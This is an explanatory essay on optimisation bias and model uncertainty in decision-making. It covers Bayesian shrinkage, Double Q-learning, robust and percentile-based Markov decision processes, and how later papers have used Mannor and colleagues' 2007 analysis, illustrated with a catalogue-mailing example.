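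Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Option A has an estimate of 10 with a typical error of 10, while option B has an estimate of 8 with a typical error of 2. The adjusted values are 2 for A and 6.9 for B, so the analyst now picks B. Unlike validation, this adjustment can therefore improve the choice as well as the forecast, and it uses all the data for both.

If the prior is right, each option's adjusted value is its expected true value given the data. The choice depends only on those data, so it adds no further information about the errors, and the expected disappointment is zero.

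This guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. In the example of the three worthless options, an analyst whose prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 halves every estimate, and the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.42. But an analyst whose prior has a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation moves every estimate halfway towards 2. The expected disappointment is then 1.42, much worse than with no adjustment. Analysts can estimate the prior's mean and spread from the options themselves, using hierarchical models like those in Smith and Winkler's paper and in Gelman's, but this works better with hundreds of comparable options than with three.

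### Double Q-learning

Choosing with one sample and valuing with another also appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in each state. It updates each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate in the next state. Taking the highest estimate introduces the same upward bias, and each update passes it back to earlier states.

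Van Hasselt uses a simulated game of roulette to show how large the effect can get. Every one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average, but after 100,000 rounds of updates, one version of Q-learning still valued every bet at more than $20. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experiences, and uses one to pick the next action and the other to value it. Its estimates can be too low, because the action it picks isn't always the best one. Van Hasselt cites Smith and Winkler for the bias but says he knows of no earlier work on the two-sample method. Mannor and colleagues had applied the same method to whole policies three years earlier.

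Double DQN, a popular later version for neural networks, uses a delayed copy of a single network as its second set of estimates. The copy makes many of the same errors as the original, so the separation is weak. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method, which trains two sets of estimates, reduced overestimation in 42 games and performed better in 47. Using fully separate networks and separate data reduced overestimation further but made the program play worse, perhaps because each network then had less to learn from.

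## How was the analysis used in robust and risk-aware decision-making?

A validation sample shows the catalogue company what its optimised policy is worth, but the search for that policy still treats every estimate as exact. At the end of the 2007 article, Mannor and colleagues write that standard algorithms improve a policy by comparing point estimates and "overlook the variance around these estimates". They also suggest using the variances to guide experiments. In a state with 9,300 records of mailing and 700 of not mailing, for example, another 700 records of not mailing would halve that action's contribution to the variance, while another 700 of mailing would cut mailing's contribution by only 7%.

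Mannor and colleagues take neither idea further, and their article contains no method for choosing a more cautious policy. In 2005 Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, and separately Garud Iyengar, had published such methods, known as robust MDPs, but Mannor and colleagues cite neither paper. Robust MDPs did not come from their analysis, and the two lines of work were connected only later, largely through Mannor's papers with other coauthors.

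### Planning for the worst model

In a robust MDP, the analyst starts from a set of plausible models instead of a single estimate. The analyst evaluates each policy under the model in the set that gives it the lowest value, then picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a history of observations to build an uncertainty set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%, and then finds the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. This also protects against the optimisation bias, because whenever the set contains the true model, no policy's worst-case value is above its true value, including that of the policy the search picks. The company gets a lower bound on the policy's value that is too high in at most 5% of samples, and it doesn't have to set data aside for validation.

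Computing it is NP-hard for sets of arbitrary shape, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2023) explain in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that researchers therefore usually assume a "rectangular" set, in which the worst transition probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for another. An algorithm can then handle each state separately, as in an ordinary MDP.

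But a rectangular set lets every error go against the company at once. Suppose each of the 64 states contributes an independent error of the same size to a value estimate. These errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is only eight times that of a single error. A worst case that puts each error at its own 5th percentile adds up all 64, so it lowers the estimate eight times as far as the 5th percentile of the sum would.

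### Weighing the worst case against the best estimate

Mannor took up this problem with Huan Xu, also at McGill. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that a worst-case policy may be mediocre under every plausible model. It also depends heavily on the edges of the set, which analysts often draw by some ad hoc rule, and it gives no special weight to the best estimate, which may be close to the truth. They propose maximising a weighted sum:

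λ × (value under the best estimate) + (1 − λ) × (value under the worst model)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary optimisation, and λ = 0 gives the robust MDP. The analyst doesn't have to choose λ in advance, because Xu and Mannor compute the best policies for all values of λ and the decision maker then picks from the resulting curve.

Their method works when only the rewards are uncertain. It describes a policy by the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. The value under the best estimate is then a weighted sum of those frequencies. If linear inequalities define the plausible rewards in each state, finding the best policy for a given λ is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Parametric linear programming then tracks the solution as λ changes.

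They tried this on a machine whose running cost is uncertain and rises with wear, and which the owner can replace at a known price. The policy with the lowest expected cost, 16.79, had a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy had an expected cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68, so it cost about 12% more on average and about 12% less in the worst case. In simulations with randomly drawn running costs, the policies based on the best estimate did well for an owner who cares only about the average, but poorly for one who puts a heavy penalty on bad outcomes. The best estimate in this test was the true average cost, so the test doesn't show how much caution would help an owner who had estimated the costs from a small sample.

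The method fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain too, as Xu and Mannor show with a small counterexample. A process starts by moving to state A or state B with equal probability. From B it always moves to state C. From A it reaches C only in the worst model, while under the best estimate it ends elsewhere with a reward of 10. State C offers a safe action with a reward of 5, and a risky one with a reward of 8 under the best estimate and 4 in the worst model. The two models get equal weight.

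- After B, both models lead to C. The risky action scores 8 + 4 = 12 and the safe one 5 + 5 = 10, so the risky action is better.
- After A, only the worst model leads to C. The risky action scores 4 and the safe one 5, so the safe action is better.

The right choice in C therefore depends on how the process got there, so a rule based only on the current state can't be optimal. The number of possible histories grows very quickly with the number of periods, which may make the general problem intractable.

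*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) replaces the single uncertainty set with a series of nested sets, each with its own confidence level. The choice of policy then depends less on where the analyst sets the boundary of any one set.

### The percentile criterion

Another way to be less cautious than planning for the worst case is to drop the least likely models. Delage and Mannor (2007) do this with a percentile criterion in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, which cites the 2007 article on bias and variance. They also propose a way to decide when actions that reduce the uncertainty are worth the money or time, much as that article had suggested. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) gives a longer treatment.

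The criterion is to find the policy, and the number y, that

maximise y subject to Prob(value of the policy ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability is over models, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data. With ε = 0.05, y is the 5th percentile of the policy's value.

Suppose policy A has an estimated value of 1.82 with a standard deviation of 0.149, and policy B has 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are normal, the 5th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below the estimate, or about 1.57 for A and 1.67 for B. A company would pick A by the estimates but B by the 5th percentile. Choosing B gives up 0.07 in expected value, about 4%, for a 5th percentile that is 0.09 higher. If the errors are independent, the probability that A is the better policy is still about two in three. The choice also depends on ε, the percentile used, because A has the higher value above roughly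 the 24th percentile.

Delage and Mannor found that some forms of the problem are efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. The easy case has known transition probabilities and normally distributed uncertainty about the rewards. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of normal quantities, so it is normal too, and its 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. This percentile, as a function of the action frequencies, has no local maximum below the global one where a search could get stuck.

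The best policy in this case may be random, even though a known model always has a best policy that is deterministic. Take one state and two actions, each with an estimated reward of 1 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Always taking the same action gives a 5th percentile of 0.836 per period, while choosing between them at random with equal probability gives 0.884 because the two errors partly cancel.

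The floor y is only as reliable as the prior used to compute it. In the earlier example of optimisation bias, two actions were identical and worthless. An analyst with no useful prior picks the action with the higher average and puts the floor 1.645 standard deviations below that average. Over repeated samples, the floor is too high almost 10% of the time, not 5%, because a large enough overestimate of either action will make it too high.

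### Which of the 2007 formulas they used

Uncertain transition probabilities are the hard case, and this is where the earlier analysis comes in. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes how Delage and Mannor approximate the solution when the transition probabilities have a Dirichlet distribution. They choose the policy that maximises

F = average over starting states of (Ŷ + α²X̂Q̂Ŷ)

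The second term is the Bayesian correction that Mannor and colleagues give in the online appendix to the 2007 article. The part of the correction that involves B drops out, because the survey assumes known rewards that depend only on the state and action. (Both the appendix and the survey print the general formula without the X that belongs in front of B. That makes no difference here, but it would matter to anyone who used the formula with uncertain rewards.)

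F approximates the average value over plausible models. It isn't a percentile and doesn't include the variance formula. In the earlier one-customer example, the correction raises the value from 1.818 to 1.830, so uncertainty can slightly increase a policy's estimated value. Maximising F would normally select policy A over policy B, although A has the lower 5th percentile.

A large-sample theorem justifies F. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the policy that maximises F falls short of the best achievable percentile by an amount of order 1/√(εN), where N is the count for the least-tried state and action. A bound of this form makes sense because, for any distribution, the 5th percentile is at most about 4.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the standard deviation here shrinks like 1/√N.

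This guarantee is weak because the margin between A's percentile and its estimate also shrinks like 1/√N, so the theorem allows an error as large as the margin meant to provide caution. The plug-in estimate would satisfy a bound of the same order, since the correction in F is only of order 1/N. F is also hard to maximise because it can have several peaks, though according to the survey, global search methods have found useful policies in practice.

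An analyst who wants the 5th percentile could use the 2007 variance formula directly, subtracting 1.645 standard deviations from each candidate policy's estimate and comparing the results. This is quick for ten candidate mailing rules and becomes hard only when the computer has to search all possible policies.

Bertuccelli and How (2008) borrowed the vocabulary more than the formulas. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes Using Sigma Point Sampling*, they say they are interested in the "parametric variance" of an MDP, a term they credit to Mannor and colleagues. Their method optimises for the worst case over a few models placed at set distances from the average model. In a machine-repair problem, five such models were enough to find the worst-case value of 28, while random sampling had not found it after 1,200 draws. The test was easy, though, because only one two-by-two table of probabilities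 was uncertain.

### Caution about the model and aversion to chance

All of these methods guard against errors in the model (parametric variance), but not against bad luck when the model is right (internal variance). A mailing policy can have a high 5th percentile even if individual customers' spending varies enormously, as long as the company knows the average well. More records reduce model error but not internal variance, so the percentile policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy as records accumulate.

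An investor with a single portfolio may also care about luck, and might maximise the expected total reward minus some multiple of its variance. This can lead to strange behaviour even when the investor knows the model exactly. Suppose the first period pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and in the second the investor can accept or refuse a certain payment of 5. Always accepting gives a total of 5 or 15, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 25. Accepting only after a first-period payment of 0 gives a total of 5 or 10, with a mean of 7.5 and a variance of 6.25. If each unit of variance counts as a loss of 0.2, always accepting scores 5, while refusing the certain payment after a good first period scores 6.25.

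The general mean-variance problem is also NP-hard, and the best action again depends on history, in this case on the rewards already received. The percentile criterion doesn't lead to the absurd choice of refusing the 5, because it applies to a policy's expected reward under each model, and refusing the 5 lowers that expected reward under every model.

### What later papers say the work showed

Researchers who work on robust methods often cite the 2004 and 2007 papers to explain why such methods are needed. Clavier and colleagues credit the 2004 paper with showing that small errors in rewards or transition probabilities can sometimes change a policy's value a great deal, and can also affect which policy is chosen.

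Mathematically, the value function is more sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities when the discount factor is close to one. For example, suppose a customer brings in 1 each period while active. With a discount factor of 0.996, raising the probability of staying active from 0.998 to 0.999 increases the customer's value by 20%. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same change increases it by 0.1%. Mannor and colleagues warned of this in 2007.

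The pattern is much less dramatic in the catalogue data, where the estimate's standard deviation, as a share of the value, was about the same at α = 0.5 as at α = 0.98 and rose sharply only at α = 0.996. If small errors in the transition probabilities had been the main problem, that share should have been smallest at α = 0.5, where such errors hardly matter. Errors in the rewards, which weren't tiny, probably explain much of the spread at low discount factors. In subsamples of 657,000 observations, the estimated reward for a move between two states was off by $4.25 on average.

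The 2004 paper is also the wrong source for the claim about policies, because it deals with policies fixed in advance. Research on uncertain MDPs had begun before that paper. Xu and Mannor cite a 2001 report on solving them and a still earlier paper on imprecise transition probabilities. Clavier and colleagues could give the impression that the 2004 paper prompted robust MDPs, because they go on to say that researchers proposed them "to handle these problems".

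*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2007 article for the claim that planning with an estimated model can lead to "suboptimal or unsafe policies". "Suboptimal" is correct, but when the company optimised on a fifth of its data, the average loss was below 1% of the optimal value at every discount factor. With only 1% of the data, the measured optimisation bias implies an average loss of at most about 6% at α = 0.98. The article doesn't support "unsafe", because a wasted catalogue costs 65 cents and Mannor and colleagues didn't study accidents or any other danger.

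Shazman and colleagues' own tests provide better evidence for that claim. In two test problems where the planner's transition probabilities were wrong, their robust planner had far fewer catastrophic failures than the standard version.

### Robust and percentile methods by 2025

The percentile problem is NP-hard, so researchers commonly solve a robust MDP instead and use its worst-case value as a lower bound on the percentile. The resulting policies are again too cautious, and much recent work looks for smaller uncertainty sets that still give a valid bound. The percentile also ignores how low the value falls in the worst 5% of models, so two policies can have the same 5th percentile even if one would bankrupt the company in those models. Some researchers instead maximise the average value over those models, known as the conditional value at risk.

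Clavier and colleagues show that finding a nearly optimal robust policy takes about as many samples as finding a nearly optimal ordinary one, provided the uncertainty set is small enough. At α = 0.98, the probabilities for any state and action can change by a total of no more than about 0.01. In the catalogue subsamples, the total error in the worst row of the table averaged at least 0.022, so a set that covered it would be too large for this result. The theorem also assumes a simulator that can try every action in every state equally often. The catalogue company had no such simulator, and it had mailed to some groups 93% of the time.

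Shazman and colleagues plan only for the current state, which makes robust planning possible when there are too many states to list. Their algorithm simulates a tree of possible futures and computes a worst-case value at each branching point. They prove that the result comes close to the best robust value however many states there are. But their formula can require, for example, about 62 million samples per action at each branching point of a tree eleven levels deep. That figure is for two actions, α = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, a set that allows a tenth of the probability to move, and a permitted error of 1 on values of up to 10. The theorem therefore provides little guarantee for the small trees that a planner can build in real time.

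The set of models has also taken on a second meaning. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses it to represent sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate. Clavier and colleagues consider a policy trained in a simulator and then used in the real world, and their set represents a mismatch between the two that more simulation won't remove. Such a set could also allow for the possibility that the catalogue company's 64 states describe its customers poorly. But the company could not tell from its records how large to make the set. It would have to rely on judgment or a field trial, and Xu and Mannor's complaint about ad hoc sets would apply again.
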